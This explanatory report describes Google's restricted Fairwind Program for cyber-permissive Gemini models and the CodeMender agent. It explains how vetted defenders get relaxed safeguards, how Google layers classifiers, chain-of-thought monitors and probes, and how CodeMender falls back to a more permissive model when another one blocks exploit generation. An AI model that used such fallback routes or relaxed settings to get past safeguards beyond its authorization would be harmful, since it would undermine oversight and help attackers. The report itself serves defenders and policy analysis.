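# Google's Fairwind Program: restricted access to AI cyber defense tools for governments and trusted organizations

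## What Google launched, and the terms needed to follow it

Google's Fairwind Program gives governments, operators of critical infrastructure and selected companies AI tools for cyber defense that most Google customers cannot use. It began on 2 September 2026, when Four Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, announced it in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Participants get limited access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model from Google's Gemini family, together with CodeMender, an AI agent that finds, confirms and repairs flaws in code.

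Flynn said the program has more than 650 participants worldwide, which Google calls "partners". SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) lists the software companies Snowflake, CrowdStrike and Datadog among them. Google is starting with organizations whose failure would hurt many people: public authorities, hospitals, telephone and energy networks, banks, and makers of software that millions depend on.

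### One flaw, from discovery to repair

One made-up example covers most of the vocabulary. Suppose a hospital lets patients book appointments on its website. The software should show patients only their own bookings, but a programmer forgot to make one little-used page check who is asking. Anyone who found that page could read strangers' appointments, and the name of the clinic would often reveal the illness. The mistake is a **vulnerability**, a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not allow. It may go unnoticed for years.

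An **exploit** is input or code that uses a vulnerability. Here it would be a request that reliably brings up somebody else's appointment. Defenders write exploits as well as thieves, because code that looks dangerous is often harmless (another part of the program may catch the problem first), and a working exploit proves that the vulnerability is real. The hospital's security team would test the exploit in a **sandbox**, a closed-off environment where code can run without reaching the rest of the system, rather than on the live site. The sandbox could hold a copy of the booking software filled with imaginary patients.

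A **patch** is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. For the booking site, it might be a few lines that add the missing check. Even a short patch can leave another way to the records open, or break something that used to work, such as a mother's access to the appointment she made for her child. The team therefore runs the exploit again to confirm that it fails, then runs the ordinary tests.

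Now suppose the team wants an AI model's help. What they would ask for is more or less what a thief would ask for: look through this program, find a way in, show that it works. Security work that serves defenders and attackers alike is a **dual-use task**. The program's own web page, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, gives as examples authorized threat simulation, malware analysis and reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates by taking it apart. (Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory.)

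AI companies build **safeguards** into their models, which are training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Google also calls these "guardrails" and "mitigations". A model usually can't reliably tell who is using it, so safeguards strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes stop defenders too. Raluca Ada Popa, who leads security for Gemini, and Flynn ran into this problem when they compared several models on the system that checks new changes to the Chrome browser for flaws. They report in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026) that they had to leave out competitors' models newer than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, because those models refused the work. To address this problem, Google offers a **cyber model**, a version of Gemini that blocks less security work and is available only to users Google has approved.

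The last term, **harness**, means the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a sequence of steps. A model by itself only takes in and puts out text, so it cannot open the hospital's code, start the sandbox or rerun the tests. People usually call a model working inside a harness an agent, which is why Google calls CodeMender a harness in some places and an agent in others. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* describes CodeMender as a harness that DeepMind keeps updating, plus a selection of models, so the model inside can change. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* quotes Google as saying that "the agent is better than the model by itself".

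### The problem Google says it is solving

Flynn presents the program as an alternative to two flawed options for organizations that want AI to look after their code. A very large model may cost a lot to run and be hard to control across a big codebase. A smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may struggle with complicated repairs, and the organization has to build its own harness. Google offers a small, fast model with special training in security and a harness already built.

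The argument for a small model is that it can check more of the ways a program might run. A large program can run its instructions in an enormous number of different orders, called paths, and a flaw like the one in the booking software may appear on only a few of them. Popa and Flynn argue that one expensive call to a huge model becomes a bottleneck in this search. CodeMender instead calls a cheap model several times to examine many more paths, then merges the findings into a single report. In one of Google's tests, it made up to five calls for each report. Cheap calls also make it practical to scan code every time a programmer changes it.

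Fixing flaws may now be harder than finding them. Constellation Research puts discovery at minutes to days, and developing, testing and approving a patch at 20 to 70 days. Flynn claims that defenders can generate verified, ready-to-deploy patches in minutes instead of weeks. The figures are not quite comparable, because the 20 to 70 days include testing and approval inside the organization. CodeMender does not remove that stage. It submits its fixes as proposed changes for review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. If the hospital's managers take three weeks to approve a change, even a patch written in four minutes cannot be deployed before then.

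There is also some evidence that even quick patching comes too late. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). A negative average means that attackers were often using a flaw before a patch existed. Defenders have to find such flaws before attackers do, which is a reason to want better discovery as well as faster repair.

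Google restricts the tools because they are dual-use. If cost were the only problem, it could sell the cheap model to everybody. Popa and Flynn wrote in July that a limited release lets defenders find and fix critical flaws first and makes wider misuse less likely. Flynn made the same case in his September post, using the phrase "adaptation window" for the period in which trusted defenders can harden their systems before attackers get the new abilities. That post is also a product announcement, and both of the poor choices in Flynn's dilemma are things that Google's competitors offer. Google did not limit the program to small models, and within a month it had added Gemini 4 Argon, a general frontier model.

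### From research project to pilot to program

Popa and Flynn (2025) presented CodeMender in *Introducing CodeMender* on 6 October 2025, eleven months before Fairwind, as research into fixing software flaws. Google already had automated systems for finding flaws, and Popa and Flynn expected that people would find it increasingly hard to keep up with the results. In six months of work, CodeMender had produced 72 security fixes that went into open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn hoped at that point to release a tool that all software developers could use.

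On 21 July 2026 Google turned CodeMender into a managed product for its cloud customers, running on ordinary Gemini models. This moved the harness toward the wide release the researchers had hoped for, though how open it was at launch is a little unclear. Infosecurity Magazine describes a public preview, while TechRepublic reported that only selected enterprise customers could have it, for testing and evaluation and not for production. On the same day Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, the cyber model best suited to CodeMender. Only governments and trusted partners would get this model, in a limited pilot and only through CodeMender.

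Google disclosed little about the pilot. Two days after the announcement, TechRepublic noted that the company had published no selection criteria, prices or date for a general release. There was also no standalone API, so a customer's own software could not call the model directly.

Google launched Fairwind six weeks after the pilot's announcement, with a newer model, and published the number of participants and the conditions for access. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, go through a background check, and agree to rules on who may use the models and for what.

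In the pilot, the cyber model ran only inside CodeMender. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Hacker News that this made it easy for Google to allow the agent's defensive functions and switch off other cyber activity (*Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI to Find and Fix Software*, 2026). According to the Fairwind page as of late November 2026, participants with access to cyber models "can use" them in CodeMender, which suggests this is optional. The permitted tasks now also include threat simulation and malware analysis, which go well beyond finding and patching flaws in one's own code. The spokesperson had said in July that Google planned to add red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to test it.

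If that reading is right, Google can no longer rely on the harness alone to prevent misuse. It has to rely more on its choice of participants and the rules they accept.

### Early access and standing access

Participants can get two different things from Fairwind, which are easy to confuse because Google uses the term "head start" when discussing both.

Early access means using a new model before its general release. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to Fairwind defenders, with developers, businesses and consumers to follow later, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). General release came thirteen days later, on 13 October, the date of Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores* gives the same two dates.

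Standing access means being able to use a version of a model that blocks less security work, and general release does not end it. Google gave the defenders a version of Argon without cyber guardrails. After ordinary Argon had gone on general release, Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* still listed a separate "Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive" for Fairwind customers, and noted that the ordinary model has built-in safety features that may block requests. (The overview also lists Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced only on 28 October, so it describes the position after Argon's head start was over.)

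The September launch was almost entirely about standing access. Google released the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash to developers, businesses and paying consumers on the same day it opened Fairwind, and it says in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that both models share the same underlying intelligence. Participants therefore got no head start on that shared core, but they did get access to the Cyber version. Google says it is keeping that version to trusted defenders because of its "more permissive set of mitigations", and it set no date for releasing it to anyone else.

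Early access to Argon would have given the hospital with the faulty booking site thirteen days to search its code with a model that a thief could not yet use. On 13 October the thief gets access to ordinary Argon, but the hospital keeps a version that will write the exploit and test it in the sandbox, which the thief's version is more likely to refuse to do. How much this difference helps the hospital depends on how well the ordinary model's safeguards hold up against someone determined to get past them.

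The 650 or more participants may not all have both benefits. Google DeepMind says the program gives high-priority defenders in general early access to advanced models, but that only "a set of" participants get the cyber models. The number with standing access may well be smaller than 650.

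## How organizations are admitted and what they must agree to

Google published no selection criteria for the July pilot, TechRepublic noted. At the September launch, Flynn said access would go first to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and "core technology platforms" (the makers of widely used software).

Technology platforms are included because their fixes also protect the people who use their software. A company that fixes a popular database protects every user who installs the update, whereas a hospital that fixes its booking site protects its own patients.

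Google uses the three groups to decide who gets access first, and other organizations may get it later. Flynn wrote that Google would widen access over time. Google also accepts academic research as a purpose for access, although universities don't belong to any of the three groups unless they run a hospital.

### Applying to Google

An organization applies through its Google Cloud account team, the staff who handle its business with Google's cloud division. Google DeepMind points organizations that are not yet Cloud customers to the instructions for becoming one. This is practical because the tools run in Google's cloud, but it means that an applicant such as a hospital has to start with Google's commercial staff. Google has not said whether a large contract helps an applicant get in. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells applicants to its own cyber program that a purchase alone does not guarantee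 access.

Google then runs a background check covering the organization's "security history" and "record of ethical operations". Security history presumably means past breaches and how the organization handled them. It matters because an attacker who gets into a participant's network may also gain access to the model. But a clean history can mean good defenses or undetected intruders. Applying the criterion strictly would also turn away some of the hospitals that most need help.

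An applicant's ethical record is relevant to a different risk, that the participant itself will misuse the model. A company that has sold spyware to dictators is easy to judge. Governments are one of Google's priority groups, but they are harder to judge because some run cyber defense and offensive hacking from the same agency. Google has not said how it would assess such an applicant. It also says that it checks organizations, so participants seem to be responsible for screening the people who will use the model.

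Google alone decides which organizations get access. Organizations can ask for it, so TecnoAndroid's *Google Fairwind Program*, an Italian commentary from September 2026, is not quite right to describe access as by invitation. Read literally, Google's promise to respond "as soon as we can" covers only eligible partners who meet its criteria.

Diario TI reported that Gemini 4 Carbon went first to a subset of cyber defense teams and would reach the other admitted participants gradually.

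### The conditions of use

If the hospital is admitted and receives a cyber model, it may give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. Incident responders contain an attack and clean up after it, and penetration testers attack their own organization's systems with permission. The rule keeps the model away from most of the staff, any of whom might misuse it through carelessness, out of anger or for money. Its effectiveness depends on how the hospital defines these teams. Google's published rules set no maximum number of users, so a manager could label the whole IT department "cybersecurity" and still formally comply.

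The hospital also has to enforce the limit in its own cloud settings. In its CodeMender documentation, Google Cloud treats access to the cyber models as belonging to a "project", the unit a customer uses to group its cloud services and bills. If the hospital lets a web designer run CodeMender in a project that has this access, the designer may well be able to use the cyber model too.

The team rule is hardest on organizations that have no security team. A small hospital may pay an outside firm to do this work, but the rule appears to exclude that firm by specifying "internal", so the hospital could have access to a model that nobody is allowed to use. Programmers are not on the list either, but that matters less because the security team can send them a finished patch to review.

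Each person must sign in individually, which Google calls user-level authentication. With a shared account, nobody could tell who had typed a suspicious request. The rule is harder to apply to automated scans, such as one that starts whenever a programmer changes the code, because no person signs in. Programs often identify themselves with an API key, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. Google's program page does not explain how the rule applies to such scans. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security workers fuller use of the company's Claude models, API keys in the lowest tier last at most seven days, and Anthropic will stop accepting them in that tier on 15 December 2026.

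Google also requires multi-factor authentication, which means signing in with something in addition to a password, often a six-digit code from a phone. Flynn's post mentions only this general requirement, but according to the program page, the authentication must also resist phishing, which is considerably stricter. In a phishing attack, the attacker lures an employee to a copy of the sign-in page. The employee types in the password and code, and the attacker enters both on the real page before the code expires.

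Passkeys and hardware security keys prevent this, because the employee has no code to give away. A passkey exists only on the employee's device, and signing in with it proves that the person has the device and can unlock it, according to Google's *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program*. Malicious software on the employee's computer can still wait until the employee has signed in and then send its own requests, or a caller may trick the help desk into registering a new key. Anthropic requires participants in its higher tiers to use devices the organization controls and to restrict outgoing network traffic, which makes infection less likely and an infected computer less useful to an attacker. Google asks for "applicable access controls" but does not list them on its program page.

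Participants must also track which employees have access and how they use it. Tracking is meant to catch an employee who signs in properly and then looks for flaws in another organization's software, which sign-in rules would not prevent. The log helps only if someone reads it, and even a careful reader may not recognize misuse. For example, a hospital employee's request to find a way into some booking software looks much the same whether the software belongs to the hospital or to another clinic. Google has not said publicly what the log must contain, how long participants must keep it, or whether Google can ask to see it. A participant that discovers misuse in its own log also has a reason not to report it, since it might lose access to the program.

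Google does not let participants share, redistribute or sell access to the models. Without this ban, the background check would be pointless, because one approved company could provide access to everyone Google had turned down. But Google's wording covers only access and does not mention results, such as a working exploit, which a participant could easily send by email. A complete ban on sharing results would do harm, however, because a hospital that finds a flaw in software it bought should tell the maker.

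The ban on sharing is awkward for security companies, which Flynn includes in the program as "cybersecurity partners", because their business is protecting other people's systems. Anthropic requires participants in its own program to get separate approval for each service they offer to clients. A security firm's staff may then use Claude on a client's behalf if the client sees only finished results that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also takes applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. Under rules like these, the small hospital could get help through its outside firm. Google may allow something similar in its contracts, but neither its launch post nor its program page describes such an arrangement.

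### Permitted and forbidden work

Google permits dual-use tasks for defense and academic research, and gives three examples. In authorized threat simulation, testers imitate a real attacker, with permission, to find out whether the defenders notice and how far an intruder could get. Malware analysis means studying hostile software to learn what it does and how to detect it. Reverse engineering helps when, for example, a hospital depends on a scanner whose maker will not share the source code. Google introduces the examples with "including", so other tasks may qualify. Building an exploit to confirm a vulnerability presumably qualifies, since CodeMender does this.

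Google forbids use for any other purpose, including real attacks. According to Diario TI, it also forbids participants to create malware, a ban that can be hard to apply. Testers who want to know whether the hospital could survive ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) might write a harmless imitation that spreads through a test network and locks dummy files. It would share much of its code with real ransomware. Anthropic explicitly allows its approved red teams to develop offensive tools, but Google has not said on its program page whether such an imitation would count as malware.

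The word "authorized" also needs a definition. OpenAI limits its users to systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and Google probably means much the same.

### The schemes of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both divide their programs into tiers and ask for more evidence as the permitted work gets more dangerous. Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to organizations and to individuals, such as independent researchers, who verify their identity with government photo ID. It relaxes the safeguards for work like malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorized attacks, but only for organizations, with at most 75 users each. An in-house red team has to document its employer's security program and show its own competence, for example with professional certificates or a redacted test report. Specialized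 Access covers attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfer systems. It allows 25 users, and Anthropic and the US government review every applicant together. In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a service offline), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

OpenAI's scheme, called Trusted Access for Cyber in June 2026, is now Daybreak Trusted Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue, and the eligibility checks for individuals include identity verification and hardware security keys. With Blue, some models refuse fewer requests, but the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards unless the organization also has Red. Red gives access to the specialized cyber models and is not open to individuals.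 The most advanced of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. The relaxed settings are off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects. Some safeguards stay on even in Red, and unauthorized attacks remain forbidden.

Google describes a single admission process, for organizations, and no separate route for individual researchers. It may well sort participants by risk internally, since it gives cyber models to only some of them. Google includes governments among the first to get access. In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and that it considered the risk of someone being compelled to hand over access, though it also has an application route for government red teams.

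### What Google has left unstated

Google's launch post and the main text of its program page omit much that an applicant would want to know. Participants agree to "specific terms", which may cover some of this, but Google does not include them on the page.

Google has named its priority groups and the two subjects of the background check, but it has not explained what it means by "our criteria." An energy company that suffered a breach two years ago cannot tell whether it is worth applying. A detailed list would help an impostor prepare a convincing application, which is a reason to be vague. Anthropic still publishes its list, including which professional certificates count, and relies on checking the evidence against public registries.

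Nor has Google given a refusal rate. It reports more than 650 participants without saying how many organizations applied. If 700 did, the background check is close to a formality, and if 20,000 did, it is severe. (Anthropic and OpenAI do not give refusal rates on their program pages either.)

Google does not describe an appeal process. TecnoAndroid pointed out that Google has no duty to give reasons and that organizations it excludes have no way to challenge the decision. Anthropic does not describe a formal appeal process either, but rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though it admits that Red Team Access decisions are running late.

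Google Cloud charges for CodeMender by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Diario TI reported an introductory price for Gemini 4 Carbon of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, rising later to $4 and $20. Only Fairwind participants could use Carbon at the time, so the price presumably applied to them, but Diario TI did not distinguish between the ordinary model and its cyber version. Google has not said in its launch post or on the program page whether it charges for membership.

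The lack of any described audit is more serious, because nearly all the conditions depend on participants policing themselves. Google has not said that it inspects their logs or tests their controls. Its privacy promises for CodeMender would make some checks difficult, because no Google engineer can read customer data in the live system and Google deletes session data after seven days at most. Google does receive figures such as the number of tokens used and how long commands ran, so it might notice a sudden jump in activity without seeing what the activity was. A hospital has good reasons to want this privacy, since its sessions contain its code and details of flaws it has not yet fixed. Anthropic, by contrast, requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review the warnings from its automated systems.

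Google has not announced any penalties either. It could presumably cut off a participant that broke the rules, but it does not say this, or who would investigate, in the launch post or the main text of the program page. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access when it sees violations, and treats serving clients without approval as grounds for removal. In Anthropic's developer console, an organization that exceeds its tier's user limit loses the program's access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

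## The cyber models and the safeguards they relax

By November 2026, participants with access to the cyber models could choose among three in CodeMender. Google Cloud lists each alongside an ordinary model with nearly the same name.

| Cyber model | Ordinary twin | Google's wording for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Gemini 3.8 Flash | "more permissive set of mitigations" |
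| Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive | Gemini 4 Argon | "without cyber guardrails" |
| Gemini 4 Carbon for cyber | Gemini 4 Carbon | "cyber-permissive" (in the model's identifier) |

Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, the model from the July pilot, is no longer on the list.

A cyber model may be more capable at security work than the ordinary version, or it may only refuse fewer requests. The pilot model was more capable. Popa and Flynn say Google fine-tuned it, or gave a finished model further training on a narrower subject. When Google tested the pilot model without guardrails on hard-to-find flaws, it still did much better than ordinary 3.5 Flash.

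The difference in skill between the Cyber and ordinary versions is less clear for 3.8. Google says "rigorous training" in cybersecurity helped improve the core that both versions share, so ordinary 3.8 Flash, which anyone can pay to use, benefited too. Google does not say in its launch post how much further training the Cyber version received.

The defenders' version of Argon may have the same skills as Argon itself. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that Google had trained Argon to be highly capable at cyber defense. His statement, in Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*, does not mention separate training for the defenders' version.

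Google had once planned to do without cyber models. "You shouldn't expect to see a cyber version that's different," Google Cloud executive DeSouza said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*. He preferred a strong general model with good tools and controls around it. Google then released a specialized model, but Argon Cyber Permissive is fairly close to what he described.

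### What the models learned from

Popa and Flynn say that records of real flaws from two Google services help the company identify the best vulnerabilities for teaching its models. OSV.dev is a database of more than 700,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. OSS-Fuzz has more than ten years of results from feeding open-source programs huge amounts of malformed input to see what makes them crash.

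The alternative is synthetic examples, such as a short program with a deliberately planted flaw. A model trained on these may spot a missing check in forty lines of code but overlook one that depends on three files by different programmers. Real records also often link a flaw to the change that removed it, so a model can learn to fix flaws as well as find them.

Google's models also learn to use standard security tools and to read projects with millions of lines of code, such as Chromium, the open-source basis of the Chrome browser. Some of their tasks take hours of continuous work. Popa and Flynn described this training when they introduced the pilot model. Google's post about 3.8 does not include this description, but the later models presumably learned in a similar way.

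Google says in that post that it invested in fixing vulnerabilities from the start and prioritized this over offensive abilities like exploitation, but it does not explain how. If Google left exploitation exercises out of the training, the model should be worse at attacking than it could have been. But if Google only added more repair exercises, the model may attack just as well as it would have without them.

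### Which safeguards Google relaxed

Google protects its ordinary models with several layers of safeguards, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* (2026), his review of Google's safety documents. Google filters the training data, then shapes the model's behavior through further training. While the model is in use, classifiers check text for dangerous content, and simpler rules search for known patterns. Monitors check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google also looks for deliberate misuse after release and can take action against accounts.

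Another layer consists of probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They add little computation because they use activity the model has already produced. The researchers got the best accuracy with little computation by combining the probes with a prompted classifier, a language model instructed to judge the request. Google has since put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini.

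Many of these layers are outside the model, so Google can make a more permissive version without training a new model, by switching off a filter or setting it to block only the most suspicious requests. Refusals that the model learned in training are harder to remove, and removing them may require more training. Neither the launch post for 3.8 Flash Cyber nor the CodeMender documentation specifies which layers Google changed.

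Google calls 3.8 Flash Cyber "more permissive", which suggests that it still has some cyber safeguards. It describes the defenders' version of Argon as "without cyber guardrails", which suggests that this version has none, but Google Cloud calls the same version "Cyber Permissive". *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) leaves out the word "cyber", which makes the access sound broader than Google said it was. Ordinary 3.8 Flash also has safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google describes 3.8 Flash Cyber as more permissive only for cybersecurity. Google has not suggested in either announcement that participants could get help with such weapons.

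Google most likely relaxed the blocks on security work and kept the others. It is unclear whether any cyber block remains in Argon Cyber Permissive. "Permissive" is probably the safer description, because the model could still refuse some requests as a result of its training, even if Google turned off every cyber filter.

Google also counts vetting participants as a safeguard. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the Fairwind Program under "Safety and Security Mitigations", in the same chapter as training and filters.

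### When a model blocks a request

Suppose CodeMender has scanned the hospital's booking software and reported that one page may show patients other people's appointments. If the security team asks it to confirm this, CodeMender has to build the software and try to exploit the flaw. Google Cloud gives vulnerability verification and exploit generation as examples of what ordinary Argon and Carbon may block.

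If the employee has selected ordinary Argon and it blocks the request, CodeMender automatically tries again with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. If the hospital's project has access to that model, it can attempt the exploit in the sandbox, and the team may find out that the flaw is real. If not, CodeMender falls back to ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same happens when Carbon blocks a request.

The participant therefore gets a smaller model than the one the employee chose, but one less likely to refuse the job. The employee could have avoided the block by choosing Argon Cyber Permissive at the start. Users have to select that version by name because the automatic retry uses only 3.8 Flash Cyber. CodeMender defaults to ordinary 3.8 Flash, even for participants, unless they change the setting.

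A clinic outside the program gets ordinary 3.8 Flash, which may or may not confirm the flaw. 3.8 Flash has safeguards against cyberattacks too, and Google Cloud does not explain in its overview what happens if that model also blocks the request. It presumably accepts some requests that Argon blocks, or there would be little point in falling back to it. Google may have given it looser filters because the company considers it less dangerous. Google Cloud says only that the verification command "works best with a cyber model".

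If the attempt fails, the clinic still knows about the suspected flaw and can ask CodeMender for a patch, but somebody has to check by hand whether the flaw is real. That might take an afternoon for one report, and far too long for four hundred reports that are mostly false alarms. Participants without access to the cyber models are in the same position.

Because of the automatic retry, an employee outside the security team may also end up using 3.8 Flash Cyber without asking for it, if they select ordinary Argon in a project that has access.

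### How dangerous Google considers the models

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the company's policy for deciding when a model's abilities call for extra protection. Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The only such level for cyberattacks is "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

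Google DeepMind does not put a number on "severe". Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says the company's work on cyber risk focuses on how much a model, as part of a larger AI system, could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. Under this approach, making it much cheaper to shut down a power grid would probably count for far more than finding the flaw in the booking site.

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that crosses it may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, so Google needs to look more closely and plan a response. Version 3.1 of the framework added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that might undermine human control, but not cyberattacks. So a model that helped petty criminals steal from small clinics one at a time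 might never reach any cyber level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes company policies, reproduces the passage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had greater cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro.

Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, did not reach any tracked or critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card for its successor, states that 3.8 Flash is not expected to reach one either, because it had no "meaningful new capabilities" in the areas the framework covers. This is a little hard to reconcile with the launch post from the same month, which partly credits security training for the model's improvement. The two statements could both be true if 3.8 Flash got better at finding and repairing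 flaws without getting much better at high-impact attacks. The card includes no cyber test results that would show whether this happened.

The card does not mention 3.8 Flash Cyber either. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists no card for a cyber model among those published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026. Google may think a separate card is unnecessary. Its framework treats versions that get their basic abilities from the same main training run as one model, and it assesses what a model could do without safeguards. The assessment of ordinary 3.8 Flash should therefore cover much of what the cyber model can do, but it would miss any skills the cyber model gained from its own training. The framework also calls for additional testing of new versions, so Google may have tested the cyber model without publishing a card for it.

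Argon's result is more worrying. Mowshowitz quotes Google as saying it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical level for cyberattacks. That is weaker than a finding that Argon reached the level, but Google also reported a significant step up from earlier Gemini models in the areas the framework covers.

"Unmitigated" means without safeguards. The public gets Argon with cyber safeguards, while participants with Argon Cyber Permissive get a model much closer to the one in Google's warning. Google published the safety report in October, after the first defenders had received Argon, although Google may have finished the tests earlier.

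The framework allows this kind of release. If a model reaches a critical level, Google has to write a safety case arguing that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body has to accept that case before Google releases the model outside the company. Google can count user verification as a safeguard and consider that a small private release may be much less risky than a public one. It can also consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

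Google may skip the full capability assessment for some low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. More than 650 organizations would hardly count as a small number, though fewer of them have the cyber models.

The framework does not explain why Google restricted 3.8 Flash Cyber. It requires no restriction if the model is below every level, as Google expects its twin to be. But it allows Google to take stricter measures for other reasons, and Google said it limited the July pilot because the technology is dual-use.

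Mowshowitz found the Argon safety report frustrating because he often could not tell what its scores meant. He notes that AI companies increasingly run a range of tests and then make an overall judgment. He thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture, and fails completely if the people in charge only want to look safe. He considers the three major labs' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything. In the cyber part of the framework, Google names no test score at which it would have to withdraw a permissive model from participants.

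### Whether a repair-focused model favors defenders

A patch for a hospital's booking site is nearly useless to a thief, so if Google's training improved only repair, it would help defenders almost exclusively. But CodeMender confirms a flaw by trying to exploit it, and Google DeepMind acknowledges on the program page that the same capabilities can become "an equally powerful threat" in the wrong hands.

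Google's own use of the pilot model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, shows that it can also attack effectively, even though Google put repair first. Popa and Flynn report that Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team used the model on Google's systems and in two hours found several serious flaws, including some that would let an outsider run code. They say the model then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past standard protections. This helped defenders because the team worked for Google and could fix the flaws.

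An attack takes more than a working exploit, however. A thief has to make the exploit work on the live site without anyone noticing and then profit from the stolen records, while the hospital only needs it to work in a sandbox, on a copy of the software that the team built itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to identify the bottlenecks in an attack where a model's help would matter most. A cyber model could remove the main obstacle for a thief who can't write exploits, but it would matter less to a gang that already has plenty of them and struggles mainly to avoid the police.

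Yinon Costica, co-founder of the Google-owned security company Wiz, argued in Infosecurity Magazine that defenders get more out of the same model because they know more about their own systems. For example, a hospital can give the model its source code and explain which patients should see which records, while an attacker has to guess. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read the code too.

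It may also shrink as models improve. Help Net Security describes a test by Wiz in which models probed live web systems without seeing the source code, much as an outside attacker would. Argon did better than 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping possible ways in, finding vulnerabilities and producing evidence that they were real. An attacker with the same access to Argon could try this on the hospital's booking site without having its source code.

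## How CodeMender finds, confirms and repairs a flaw

CodeMender has two parts. A group of AI agents in Google's cloud decides which code to read, what might be wrong with it and what to try next. A client program, installed on the customer's computer, reads files and runs commands for the agents. The user types instructions into the client and sees the results there.

The client reads any file the agents need and sends them the relevant part. It also runs their tests and sends back the output. Google Cloud says that building, testing and trial attacks all take place on machines the customer manages, never on Google's. Constellation Research reports that customers can also deploy CodeMender on their own premises or in other companies' clouds, presumably meaning the client.

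People can use the client from a command line or code editor, or run it unattended in a pipeline, the automated system that builds and tests each new version of a program.

Google divides the work into three stages: find, verify and fix. Suppose the hospital also runs a small program, written in the language C, that imports test results from outside laboratories. The importer sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the patient's name and copies the name in without checking its length. A 300-character name overruns that space and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. The importer usually then crashes, but a skilled attacker may be able to choose the extra characters so that it runs the attacker's commands instead.

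### Finding the flaw

The security team tells the client whether to scan the whole codebase, one folder, one file or only the files that have just changed. The team can add background in plain words, for example that the laboratories' messages arrive over the internet and may be hostile. If the team already has a list of suspected flaws from another scanner, it can import the list and skip this stage.

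According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), CodeMender has scanned file by file by default since 21 October 2026, working on several files at once to find a larger share of the flaws. Users in a hurry can choose a quick scan, which runs in a single session. A scan of recent changes reads only the changed lines and the files directly connected to them, and leaves out older flaws. That suits a daily check, but a hospital that ran only this kind of scan would miss any flaws in an importer that nobody had changed for six years.

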